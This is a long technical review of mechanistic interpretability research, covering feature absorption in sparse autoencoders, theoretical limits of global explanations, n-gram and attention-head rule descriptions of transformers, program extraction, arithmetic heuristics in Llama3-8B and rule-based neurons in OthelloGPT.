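One feature in the third layer looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision with recall (here the share of S-words on which the feature is active), was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature was inactive on "short", even though Gemma can spell that word. A second feature, for variants of "short", was active instead. The second feature's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the first's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it added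 a similar amount of "starts with S" information. Ablating the second feature affected Gemma's preference for S as the answer far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

They call this feature absorption, and it follows from the way people train autoencoders, with a penalty on the total of the feature values. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and that the activation for "short" is their sum. The autoencoder can rebuild this activation from two features with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2. It can also rebuild it just as accurately from one feature that points halfway between the two directions, with a value of only about 1.4, the square root of 2. This second solution has the lower penalty, and it leaves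 the S-feature off for "short". Chanin and colleagues obtained the same result with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the more general feature stayed off whenever the specific one was present.

The rule "this feature is active on words that start with S" fails on "short" for a reason unrelated to spelling. The exception comes from the autoencoder that researchers use to describe the network, not from the network itself. Chanin and colleagues found this effect, called absorption, in every language-model autoencoder they tested, hundreds in all. Changing an autoencoder's size or the number of active features it allowed did not remove it. The same effect could explain an earlier case in which a feature for Arabic script stayed off on some examples of the prefix "al-" while another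 feature came on.

Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Their autoencoder has nested sets of features, from small to large, and must rebuild the activations from each set. The smallest sets have little room for a feature like "short", which favours general features without gaps. The team reported less absorption, though the rebuilt activations were slightly less accurate.

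Written explanations can also be wrong about which inputs they cover. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Jing Huang and colleagues tested some of these in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They took each description to mean that the neuron is active on all texts that mention a concept and on no others. They also tested whether changing the neuron's activity changed what the model did with the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

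### Three theoretical results and three meanings of "global"

These experiments raise the question of how hard it is to get from rules about some inputs to a description that covers every input. Recent theoretical work seems to give conflicting answers, largely because researchers use "global" to mean different things.

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) defines an explanation as a second function that predicts the model's output. A global explanation has to do so on the whole input space. Rao measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. The central result is that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on at least one input, because an explanation that agreed with the model on every input would be the same function and so have the same complexity.

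The theorem is correct but doesn't rule out much. It concerns the shortest program for the function, which can be far smaller than the network. For example, a network with a million weights that always outputs 0 has a very short and perfect explanation. An explanation that is wrong on at least one input could also be right on all the others.

Rao then considers functions whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. To explain such a function with an error of at most δ, we can divide the input space into small cells and store one value per cell. With d inputs, this takes on the order of (L/δ)^d × log(L/δ) bits. If L/δ is 10, the first factor is 100 for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. Rao concludes that the complexity of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But this calculation shows only that this many bits are enough, and a particular network may have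 a much shorter description. Rao's lower bound, rearranged, is only about d × log(L/δ) bits, which grows in proportion to d.

Rao claims that local explanations can be far less complex, with a complexity that depends only on the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size. This works when the neighbourhood is so small that one constant value is accurate enough throughout. For larger neighbourhoods, the claim doesn't follow, because the proof leaves out the information needed to store the different values. Still, the best local explanation of a given complexity is always at least as accurate in the worst case as the best global one.

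In *Unifying Formal Explanations* (February 2026), Bassan, Huang and Katz reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that some global explanations are easier to compute than local ones. Their explanations are sets of input features. A set is a local explanation for an input if the output stays the same with at least a chosen probability when those features keep their values from that input and the rest vary as they do in the data. The probability that the output stays the same is an anchor's precision. For a global explanation, the same set of features is fixed for every input, and only the average of these probabilities has to be high enough.

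A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose a model outputs 1 if both a and b are 1, and 0 otherwise, and all four inputs are equally likely. The last two columns give the probability that the output stays the same.

| a | b | Output | Nothing fixed | a fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Average | | | 62.5% | 75% |

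Fixing a makes the explanation worse for the input (1, 0), because most of the other inputs with output 0 have a = 0, but the average still goes up. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing another feature can never lower the average. A simple search can therefore start with all the features and keep removing the one that matters least, until removing any other would bring the average below the threshold. At that point, removing any group of the remaining features would also bring it below the threshold. This guarantee fails for a single input, and they prove that no efficient method exists for the single-input search in neural networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

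The efficient method for neural networks calculates the average over a fixed dataset, so its guarantee holds only for that dataset. It can also give a useless answer. If each patient in the dataset has a different identification number, fixing the number leaves only one patient, whose output stays the same, so the number alone would be a perfect global explanation of any model. Even a sensible answer, such as "age and blood pressure", identifies the features that nearly determine the output, but not the output itself. To get rules from it, someone would have to look up the output for each combination of values.

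*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, April 2026) compares global and regional scores of each feature's contribution with two popular local methods, LIME and local Shapley values. In the paper, a global score is an average over the whole population, and a regional score is the same average within one part of the input space. LIME fits a simple model around one input. Local Shapley values come from revealing the input's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the expected output.

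One of their test models outputs X₁ + X₂ if X₆ is zero or negative and X₃ + X₄ if X₆ is positive, with every feature spread evenly between −1 and 1. On an input where X₆ is negative and X₁ and X₃ are both 0.8, X₃ has no effect on the output. But in half of the orders, X₃ is revealed before X₆, when the rule X₃ + X₄ still has a 50% chance of applying. In those orders, revealing X₃ raises the expected output by 0.4, so its average contribution across all orders is 0.2, a third of X₁'s average of 0.6.

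Amoukou and Brunel regard such credit as a mistake. Someone could defend it, since Shapley values compare an input with typical inputs, and X₃ matters for half of those. But a reader who wants to know which rule applies to this input gets a mixture of two rules.

Amoukou and Brunel's own method groups inputs for which the same features matter, then measures how much worse the predictions get within each group when a feature is missing. Across 50 runs on the switching model, it found 97% of the active features, compared with 41% for Shapley values and 53% for LIME. On a model with products of features, it found 67%, and the other two each found 44%. When they gave their method the correct regions, it found 94% even on that harder model, so much of the difficulty was in finding the regions.

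| Work | Explanation | Meaning of "global" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao | A function that predicts the output | Covers every possible input | A much simpler function is wrong somewhere |
| Bassan and colleagues | A set of features | Good on average over a distribution or dataset | Easier to compute than the local version |
| Amoukou and Brunel | A score for each feature | An average over the population | Averages within the right regions beat common local methods |

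Rao argues that local explanations can be simpler, and Bassan and colleagues prove that they can also be harder to compute. These results are compatible because a short explanation may take a long time to find. An efficient way to list important features doesn't contradict Rao's theorem either, since such a list doesn't predict the model's output on every input. None of the three results provides a way to turn accurate local rules into an accurate rule for all inputs.

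### Would wider test data solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to test rules on more kinds of input, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. Just one more collection of text showed that the first reading of neuron 221 did not hold generally. A company that wants to use a model at its help desk can test the rule about "great" on a random sample of help-desk messages and find that it is right only 60% of the time there.

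Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how much each additional collection helps. For every neuron and each of 915 common words, they checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent across five bands of the neuron's activity. The following shares count only trends that run in the same direction in all the collections considered.

| Collections in which the trend holds | Share of neuron-word pairs |
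|---|---|
| One | 23–30% |
| Two | 6–11% |
| Three | 2–4% |
| All four | 1.6% |

By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show a trend in one collection and almost none would in all four, so some of BERT's regularities are general. Testing on more collections identifies them by eliminating the rest. But on average, only about half of the trends that held in three collections also held in the fourth. Some of these failures may be noise, since one band out of order is enough to break a trend. Even so, holding in three collections was weak evidence that a trend would hold in the next.

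More data helps only if it varies the feature of the input that limits the rule. For the network that learned to copy even binary numbers, that feature is the last digit. In a language model, far more features could limit a rule.

Sometimes the data already includes the relevant inputs, but the method of description misses them. Friedman and colleagues accept that their clusters might have matched the network better if the data had included deeper nesting. But they add that a feature can be essential for new inputs and still explain so little of the variation that a method based on the main directions discards it. Absorption has a similar cause. Searching more text will reveal other words like "short", but it won't remove the penalty that produced the gaps, and a list of known gaps isn't enough to predict the next one.

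Amoukou and Brunel describe an even simpler failure, in a model that outputs X₂ when X₁ is zero or positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. Their basic measure squares the effect of leaving out a feature, which removes the effect's sign, so it can't distinguish the two cases however much data there is. Adding the signed effect to the measure separates them.

In a network as small as the exclusive-or example, researchers can avoid these problems by reading a rule's domain off the weights.

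## Choosing between rules: predicting a language model from lists of text patterns

Large networks have too many weights for that, but researchers can also get clear domains by writing rules about the text itself. Anyone can check whether a text ends in "loved to" without running the model. One rule that applies to every text is enough to guarantee coverage. Choosing which rule to use is harder, because many patterns can match the same text and predict different next tokens.

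### Keep, drop or wildcard

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how well rules of this kind describe a language model. To make a rule, Nguyen takes up to seven tokens from the end of the text and, for each one, either keeps it, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard, which matches any token. The result is a pattern to look up in the model's training text. The prediction then comes from counting:

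probability of token t = number of times t follows the pattern ÷ number of times the pattern occurs

Suppose the text ends in "the tired dog". Three of the rules are as follows, with invented counts:

| "the" | "tired" | "dog" | Pattern to look up | Most common next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | keep | the tired dog | "slept", 6 times out of 10 |
| keep | drop | keep | the dog | "barked", 150 times out of 1,000 |
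| keep | wildcard | keep | the [any token] dog | "ran", 60 times out of 300 |

Dropping a token also removes its position, so the second rule counts only places where "dog" comes directly after "the". The wildcard keeps the position and lets any token fill it, which helps when the exact adjective makes little difference. All three rules apply to the text, and each gives a different most likely next token.

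The simplest rule drops every token and predicts from overall frequencies, so at least one rule applies to any text. Nguyen puts the number of distinct rules at 378 for contexts of up to seven tokens. (Nguyen's counts for shorter contexts follow a pattern that would give 610, so 378 may be a slip. Either way, there are several hundred.)

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters, or weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. For each of about 22,000 predictions on 100 new stories, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's. When rules could use only one token, the closest rule had the same top token as the model 30.0% of the time. With up to seven tokens, agreement rose to 78.0%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, agreement was 65.0%, or 67.7% with another measure of closeness. Model size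 made little difference between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

These figures are high. The TinyStories model's top prediction matched the story's next token only 69.6% of the time, and the closest rules matched the model's top prediction more often than that.

### Picking the rule after seeing the answer

To find the closest rule, Nguyen had to look at the model's output first. The measure of closeness was the distance

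d = ½ × the sum, over all tokens, of |model's probability − rule's probability|

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The rule with the smallest distance became the description of that one prediction, and a different rule could take over at the next token. In a story about a rhinoceros called Roxy, the closest rule after "Roxy loved to" was a pattern with a full stop, any one token, and "loved to". Both the rule and the model predicted "play", although the story continued with "climb". When the text reached the next "She", the closest rule was "loved to climb", any one token, and "She". This time the rule matched the story, which continued with "climbed", while the model predicted "would".

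Someone who has only the text and the rules can't repeat this. They can calculate a prediction from every rule that applies, but they don't know which prediction will be closest to the model's.

Choosing between rules after the outcome is known can make worthless rules look perfect. Suppose we have two rules, "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will be dry tomorrow". If we wait until the next evening to pick the one that was right, the pair describes every day correctly, but nobody could use it to decide whether to take an umbrella.

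Nguyen's results allow this effect to be measured because they include a fixed procedure for choosing among the suffix rules, which are part of the full set. A suffix rule keeps the last few tokens and drops everything before them. There are eight suffix rules for contexts of up to seven tokens, including one that uses overall frequencies. The procedure, called back-off, always uses the longest suffix that occurs in the training text and does not require the model's output. For "the tired dog", it uses the whole phrase if the training text contains it, otherwise "tired dog", or failing that, "dog".

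| Tokens of context | All rules, closest one each time | Suffix rules, closest one each time | Suffix rules, back-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 54.3% | 52.2% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 61.5% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 65.6% | 56.7% |

The last two columns use the same rules. At seven tokens, picking the closest rule each time gives 65.6% and back-off gives 56.7%, so access to the model's output adds 8.9 percentage points. The gap is zero with one token and widens as there are more rules to choose from. On Wikipedia, the figures at seven tokens are 52.8% and 43.9%, also a gap of 8.9 points.

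A better procedure for choosing rules might close some of the gap. Back-off is crude because it chooses a seven-token phrase that occurs once in the training text over a six-token phrase that occurs a thousand times. The suffix rules could also score above 65.6%, because Nguyen picked the rule with the closest probabilities, which isn't always one with the right top token.

### How much of the 78% is luck?

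Nguyen gives no fixed procedure for the full set of rules, so there is no baseline for the 78.0%. Going from eight rules to several hundred adds 12.4 points. Some of this gain is probably real, because a new story contains many phrases that never occur in the training text, and dropping or replacing a token makes it possible to find relevant statistics for them. But a rule is also more likely to match the model by accident when there are several hundred to choose from instead of eight.

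Nguyen considered an extreme version of this problem, with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its own token a probability of 100%. One of these rules will always have the same top token as the model, so agreement is perfect but uninformative. However, the rules would usually be far from the model's probabilities. If the model divides its probability evenly between two tokens, the distance to the nearest rule is 0.5. For the rules Nguyen actually used, the average distance to the closest one fell from 0.738 with one token of context to 0.274 with seven.

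That is good evidence against the extreme case, but it doesn't show how much luck contributes. Adding rules to a set can never increase the distance to the closest one, so some of the fall in distance is automatic. A useful control would be to build several hundred rules from an unrelated stretch of text and measure how close the best one comes to the model.

Nguyen distinguishes describing the model's predictions from explaining them, and claims only to describe them. Describing a prediction only requires finding a rule that approximates it after the fact. Explaining it would require giving reasons, and so predicting in advance when and why a particular rule applies. The 78% figure supports the claim that, for most of this model's predictions, some simple statistic of the training text has the same top token. It doesn't show that anyone can use the rules to predict the model.

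In an experiment that offers a partial explanation, Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. When the copies gave similar probabilities after a phrase, one of the suffix rules tended to come close to those probabilities, even if the phrase was rare. Agreement between the copies therefore suggests that some rule will fit, but it doesn't show which one, and checking for agreement requires training five models.

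The rules also leave out anything a model learns from the prompt, such as a new name that an induction circuit repeats. Nguyen thinks current language models clearly go well beyond such rules, for example when asked for a rhyming poem about mathematics. The models might follow more abstract rules about categories of words, but Nguyen leaves open whether anyone could find a correct and reasonably short set of them.

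### Deriving rules from an attention head

Researchers can also look inside the model for the selection procedure. Friedman and colleagues, whose GPT-2 patterns included those for Canadian cities and Montreal, derived their rules from the equations of attention.

An attention head mixes information from the positions in the text so far, in shares that add up to 1. Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to describe both the head's input and its output as features. Whether an output feature u becomes active then depends on two kinds of score:

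- The value score of an input feature k measures how much k raises or lowers u when its position receives attention.
- The attention score of a pair (q, k) measures how strongly a feature q at the current position draws attention to a position where k is active.

Leaving out the autoencoders' errors, the two steps are:

attention share of a position = exp(s) ÷ the sum of exp(s) over all positions

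activation of u = ReLU(the sum, over positions, of attention share × v)

For each position, s is the sum of the attention scores of all pairs of active features, and v is the sum of the value scores of the features at that position. More active features count for more in both sums.

Friedman and colleagues identify three kinds of rule from these equations. In a skip-gram rule, k has a high value score and q draws attention to it, so u becomes active when the text contains k and later q. For one feature in the first layer, k is "If" and q is "then". In an absence rule, a feature draws attention but has a low or negative value score, so its presence keeps u's activation low. Counting rules arise when attention is divided among many positions and the result depends on how many there are of each kind. For example, one feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

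Another feature in the first layer is active at the end of web addresses, on the pattern "://" followed by "com", but it is suppressed when "twitter" also appears in the text. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" does almost nothing to lower the feature directly. Instead, it takes attention away from "://", because its attention score with "com" is higher, at 0.097 against 0.079.

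A calculation with invented attention weights shows how large this effect can be. Suppose exp(s) is 6 for "://", 20 for "twitter", and sums to 4 over all other positions, which contribute nothing to the feature.

| Text | Share of "://" | Share of "twitter" | Sum before the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| without "twitter" | 6/10 = 60% | none | 0.60 × 0.119 = 0.071 |
| with "twitter" | 6/30 = 20% | 20/30 = 67% | 0.20 × 0.119 − 0.67 × 0.007 = 0.019 |

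The sum falls by nearly three quarters, and about nine tenths of the fall comes from the attention that "://" loses. The exception looks like feature absorption, but at least part of it comes from the attention head's own weights. So in this case the weights determine which pattern prevails, and a researcher can calculate the outcome in advance.

Doing this for every pattern is much harder. Friedman and colleagues had 24,576 input features, which form about 604 million pairs for each output feature. They therefore took the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 features that drew the most attention to it. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs and treated each as an independent rule, but in the equations the scores of all active pairs add up. For example, the pair "if" and "then" might have a positive score, while the features for their positions have a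 negative score when the words are far apart. The rule "[If] ... [then]" would then hold only at short distances, which can't be seen from any single pair.

### What the tests on GPT-2 small measured

Friedman and colleagues tested 100 output features from each attention head of GPT-2 small. They predicted a feature to be active whenever the text contained at least one of its listed pairs. They report that around 100 skip-gram rules are enough to describe most of the features well. For the "If ... then" feature, one pair explains most of the examples, while a feature for cars needs a longer list of words such as "vehicle" and "truck". Features in higher layers needed more rules, and the rules fitted them less well.

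These results come from an easy test. For each feature, half of the examples were the texts on which it was most active, and the other half were random texts on which its activation was zero. The test included no weak activations and few texts that resemble the active ones but don't activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of these similar texts, which makes false alarms unlikely to show up.

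The even split between active and inactive texts can also make the rules look more accurate than they are. Suppose they catch 90% of the active texts and wrongly flag 5% of the inactive ones. With equal numbers of each, about 95% of the texts they flag are active. If the feature is active on only one text in a hundred, that share falls to about 15%.

Friedman and colleagues call a feature such as "twitter" a distractor, and their statements about how common distractors are seem to differ. According to the abstract, over a fourth of first-layer features involve absence rules. The introduction gives the share as over a third of skip-gram features, apparently also in the first layer, and the results section refers to a majority of skip-gram features. A layer-by-layer chart in the appendix shows that the shares rise in higher layers, so all three statements could be true if "majority" covers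 the whole model, but there is no overall percentage. The search covered only the strongest pair for each feature, so it could have missed distractors of the other pairs.

A distractor found in the weights affects the output only when it appears in the text. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram pattern also contained a distractor, and the output feature was less active on these examples on average. To check that the distractor was responsible, Friedman and colleagues added a distracting word to the start of texts that had activated a first-layer feature. The activation fell further with each added copy, up to four. The skip-gram rule alone therefore omits something that affects the feature's activation when a matching text contains a distractor.

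These rules predict whether a feature in one attention head is active, while Nguyen's predict the next token. Friedman and colleagues did not test whether their rules together predict GPT-2's next token, and Nguyen's rules don't describe how the model makes its predictions. Neither study provides a list of rules and a procedure that together compute the model's output from a text.

### One formula for every word

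Later work has tried procedures that do not depend on seeing each output first. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used one formula for all words. They predicted the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word from three quantities:

- how frequent the word is in general
- how probable it is after the four words before it, according to counts in a large body of text
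- how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words

The formula multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results to a constant. Michaelov and colleagues fitted the weights separately for more than 1,400 model versions, which came from different stages of training and ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Within each version, the same weights apply to every word, so the formula can make predictions for new words in new sentences. It worked almost as well on sentences not used in the fitting.

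The formula's accuracy depended on the stage of training. At its best point for each model, early in training, it explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the model's log-probabilities. That share later fell, most of all in the largest models, but outside the very first steps of training it was never below half. These percentages aren't comparable with Nguyen's, which measure how often the top tokens match. A fixed procedure can therefore capture a good part of a language model's behaviour, but it captures less once the model starts to do better on standard tests. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the larger models' predictions then reflect more complex cues.

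### Predicting which strategy a small model follows

On some artificial tasks, researchers can predict the choice between strategies much more closely. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on three such tasks. In one, each sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from an urn, and the model has to predict the next colour. During training, the balls come from a limited number of urns.

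A model could follow either of two strategies. Under the memorising strategy, it assumes that the balls come from one of the training urns and works out which. Under the generalising strategy, it allows for any mixture of colours and estimates the mixture from the balls it has seen. Suppose there were two training urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%, and a new sequence starts with ten red balls. Of the two urns, the 80% one is almost certainly the source, so the memorising strategy gives the next ball an 80% probability of being red. The generalising strategy gives (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, if all mixtures are treated as equally likely at the start.

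Wurgaft and colleagues describe a model's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising strategies' predictions. If the memorising strategy has a weight of 75% in this example, the average is about 83%. A formula with three adjustable numbers sets the weights by balancing how well each strategy fits the training data against how complex it is. More training urns favour generalising, because there is more to memorise. With an intermediate number of urns, the models start out close to generalising and move towards memorising as training continues. The formula doesn't use the transformers' internal weights, yet it predicted their outputs almost perfectly, including under training conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to fit it.

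This procedure does choose between rules, since it gives the mixture of strategies in advance. It works on tasks for which people can write down the best possible strategies mathematically, and even then the right list depends on the task. For sequences in which each item depends on the one before, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) needed four algorithms to describe a small transformer. The algorithms differ in what they assume about the source of a sequence and in whether they identify that source from single items or from pairs. Nobody has a comparable list for ordinary language.

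### Extracting whole programs

A program would remove the selection problem because it specifies the order of its steps and how their results combine. One way to get a program is to change the network to make it easier to read. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this by extracting readable programs from a specially designed "Discrete Transformer". This result doesn't show that ordinary transformers contain such programs.

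Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small transformers of the ordinary kind. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the network as a program. The two are equivalent if a fixed linear operation can stand in for layer normalisation, a step that rescales the network's vectors.
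2. Remove the parts of the program that make little or no difference to the output.
3. Replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations, such as "find the same token earlier in the text", wherever the output stays nearly the same.

They considered an extraction successful if, on at least 90% of the test inputs, the program made the same predictions as the network at every position that counted in training. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and then tested them on inputs of up to 150.

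| Tasks | Networks that still worked on longer inputs | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |
| Artificial languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |

One network found the most frequent character in a string. The first program for this network had 16,201,616 lines, and Huang and colleagues reduced it to three lines. The short program counts how often each character occurs and uses the counts as scores for the answer. Another program, for copying strings without repeated tokens, works like an induction circuit.

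These programs come much closer than a list of patterns to specifying a network's whole behaviour. They apply to every input of the task, and no one has to choose a rule for each prediction. But the 90% threshold still allows a program to differ from its network on one test input in ten. Huang and colleagues also tried matching the failed networks only on inputs of the lengths used in training. This failed for some networks. It worked for others, but the resulting programs might not match them on longer inputs.

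Researchers have so far produced programs that reproduce only parts of language models. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses one language model to write Python programs that reproduce the attention patterns of another model's heads from the text alone. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, and the median overlap with the real attention patterns was as high as 70% on TinyStories. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs and leaving the rest unchanged raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16% in the best case.

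Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could express a whole language model, because the model's training text is so varied. They think a model might still contain small programs for particular tasks, as induction circuits suggest. Researchers would then have to find out which of these programs run on a given text and what the model does when several affect the same token.

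## Combining rules that act at once: arithmetic, Othello and redundant components

When several components affect the same token, their combined effect seems easier to predict in a transformer, because every layer adds its output to a running total. If each component always added the same amount on the inputs in its domain, we could predict the combined effect by adding up those amounts. Researchers have tested how close networks come to this in arithmetic, in board games, and by switching off many components at once.

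### How Llama3-8B subtracts 68 from 226

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether language models calculate by a general method, like the column subtraction children learn, or remember answers from their training text. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B, an open Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, and reported similar results for three other models, including GPT-J.

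Llama3-8B has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so the prompt "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long. To find the components that matter, the researchers gave one component at a time the activity it had on a different calculation, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers moved. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The first feed-forward layer processes the two numbers and the minus sign, each at its own position.
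2. A few attention heads copy information from those positions to the last one, where the equals sign is.
3. From layer 16 onwards, the feed-forward layers at the last position build up the answer. A simple classifier can read the answer off the activity there, but not in earlier layers.

Nikankin and colleagues then held everything outside this circuit at its average activity. The circuit's faithfulness, a measure of how closely it reproduces what the full model does, averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations. A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model's score for the right answer, and 0 matches the score when every component is held at its average. The researchers tested only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the result doesn't show how well the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

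In the later layers, keeping about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of them, was enough for high faithfulness. Each of these neurons is active on some pattern in the numbers and then adds to the running total, which changes the logits, the scores that the model turns into a probability for each token. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range, which include the right answer, 158, and 30 others. Some other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for instance when the first is even, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising an answer's logit directly.

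Many neurons each raise the score for 158 a little, and only together do they put it ahead. Nikankin and colleagues call each pattern a heuristic, or rule of thumb, and the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". After looking at plots of many neurons, they defined several types of heuristic, such as "the result lies in a certain range". They counted a neuron as matching a heuristic if the prompts that activated it most and the prompts that fit the heuristic overlapped by more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched at least one heuristic. The threshold allows many exceptions, so a neuron can match a heuristic and still be inactive on some of the prompts that fit it.

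To check that the heuristics matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. On prompts that fit the heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95% to about 66%. It fell less on prompts that didn't fit. The researchers say the model still got most of the fitting prompts right because some neurons are inactive even when their heuristic applies, and because several types of heuristic support each answer. When they removed neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

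### Why a list of heuristics doesn't give the answer

A shortage of applicable heuristics does not seem to explain the model's errors. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that on average more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong. Trusting the answers with the most applicable heuristics would therefore be less accurate than guessing. The total amount that the heuristic neurons added to the correct number's logit was slightly higher for the prompts the model got right.

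That amount depends on two quantities:

contribution of a neuron to a number's logit = activation of the neuron × weight of that number in the neuron's output

A heuristic such as "active when the result is between 150 and 180" gives neither quantity exactly. The following example shows why this matters. It uses the prompt "226 − 68 =" again, with invented strengths. Each strength is a neuron's contribution to every number it raises.

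| Pattern the neuron responds to | Numbers it raises | Strength in model 1 | Strength in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 158 and 168 | 2 | 2 |
| Result ends in 8 | 158 and 168 | 2 | 2 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 158 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| First number in the 220s, second in the 60s | 168 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for 158 | | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Total for 168 | | 5 | 5 |

Both models contain the same four heuristics, and all four apply, but model 1 answers 158 and model 2 answers 168. Three of the heuristics support each number, so counting them doesn't show which answer a model will give. The last neuron is useful on 229 − 61, where the answer is 168, but misleading on 226 − 68, where the answer is 158.

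In a real model, the output weights stay fixed after training, and researchers can read them directly from the network. The activations change from prompt to prompt, and researchers have to run the model up to the layer in question to get their exact values. If they do that, they are no longer predicting the model's behaviour from a list of rules. They could try to write a more exact rule for each activation, but it would have to be accurate enough to separate totals as close as 5.5 and 5.

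Even the total for the right answer doesn't determine what the model will print, because that also depends on the totals for other answers. Nikankin and colleagues compared only the contributions to the right answer, which may be one reason why they found such a small difference between prompts the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly.

One reasonable objection to the phrase "bag of heuristics" is that simple neurons don't prove that a network lacks an algorithm. The chip in a pocket calculator consists of gates that each combine a few binary digits. No single gate can add two numbers, but together they carry out an exact method. Someone who examined the gates one by one might also report a collection of local rules. However, the chip's designers arranged the gates to give the right sum for every input the chip accepts, while Llama3-8B makes mistakes on numbers well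 within its range. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that their models read a number as one token, and that models which read one digit at a time might work differently.

Anthropic has since studied simple tasks in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a blogger's review of that research, Haiku also adds using learned heuristics rather than the standard method. One feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. Such sums always end in 5, but for 36 + 59 the rule still leaves 5, 15 and so on up to 195 as candidates, assuming both numbers have at most two digits. Other features have to supply the rough size of the answer, with effects strong enough to put 95 ahead of 85 and 105.

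### Local rules on an Othello board

Othello allows a stricter check of such rules, because a computer can work out whether a statement about the board is true in any position. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on lists of random legal moves. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

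*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network does this in two stages. The earlier layers compute whose disc, if any, is on each square. From the fourth layer onwards, this can be recovered from the network's activity with more than 99% accuracy using a simple linear formula. The later layers use this board state to determine which moves are legal.

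In 2024, other researchers found neurons in both stages that seem to follow local rules. One of them, in an early layer, follows the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This is often right, because a disc on A4 needs another at the far end of the line to capture anything. But the rule also applies when D4 is empty, and then it wrongly marks D4 as occupied. Other neurons have to cancel that error, so the rule alone doesn't give the network's final representation of the board.

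Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the state of the board, using at most four questions in a row, such as "does E2 hold an opponent's disc?" In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They worked less well in the early layers, and the four-question limit meant they could miss a neuron that needs five conditions at once.

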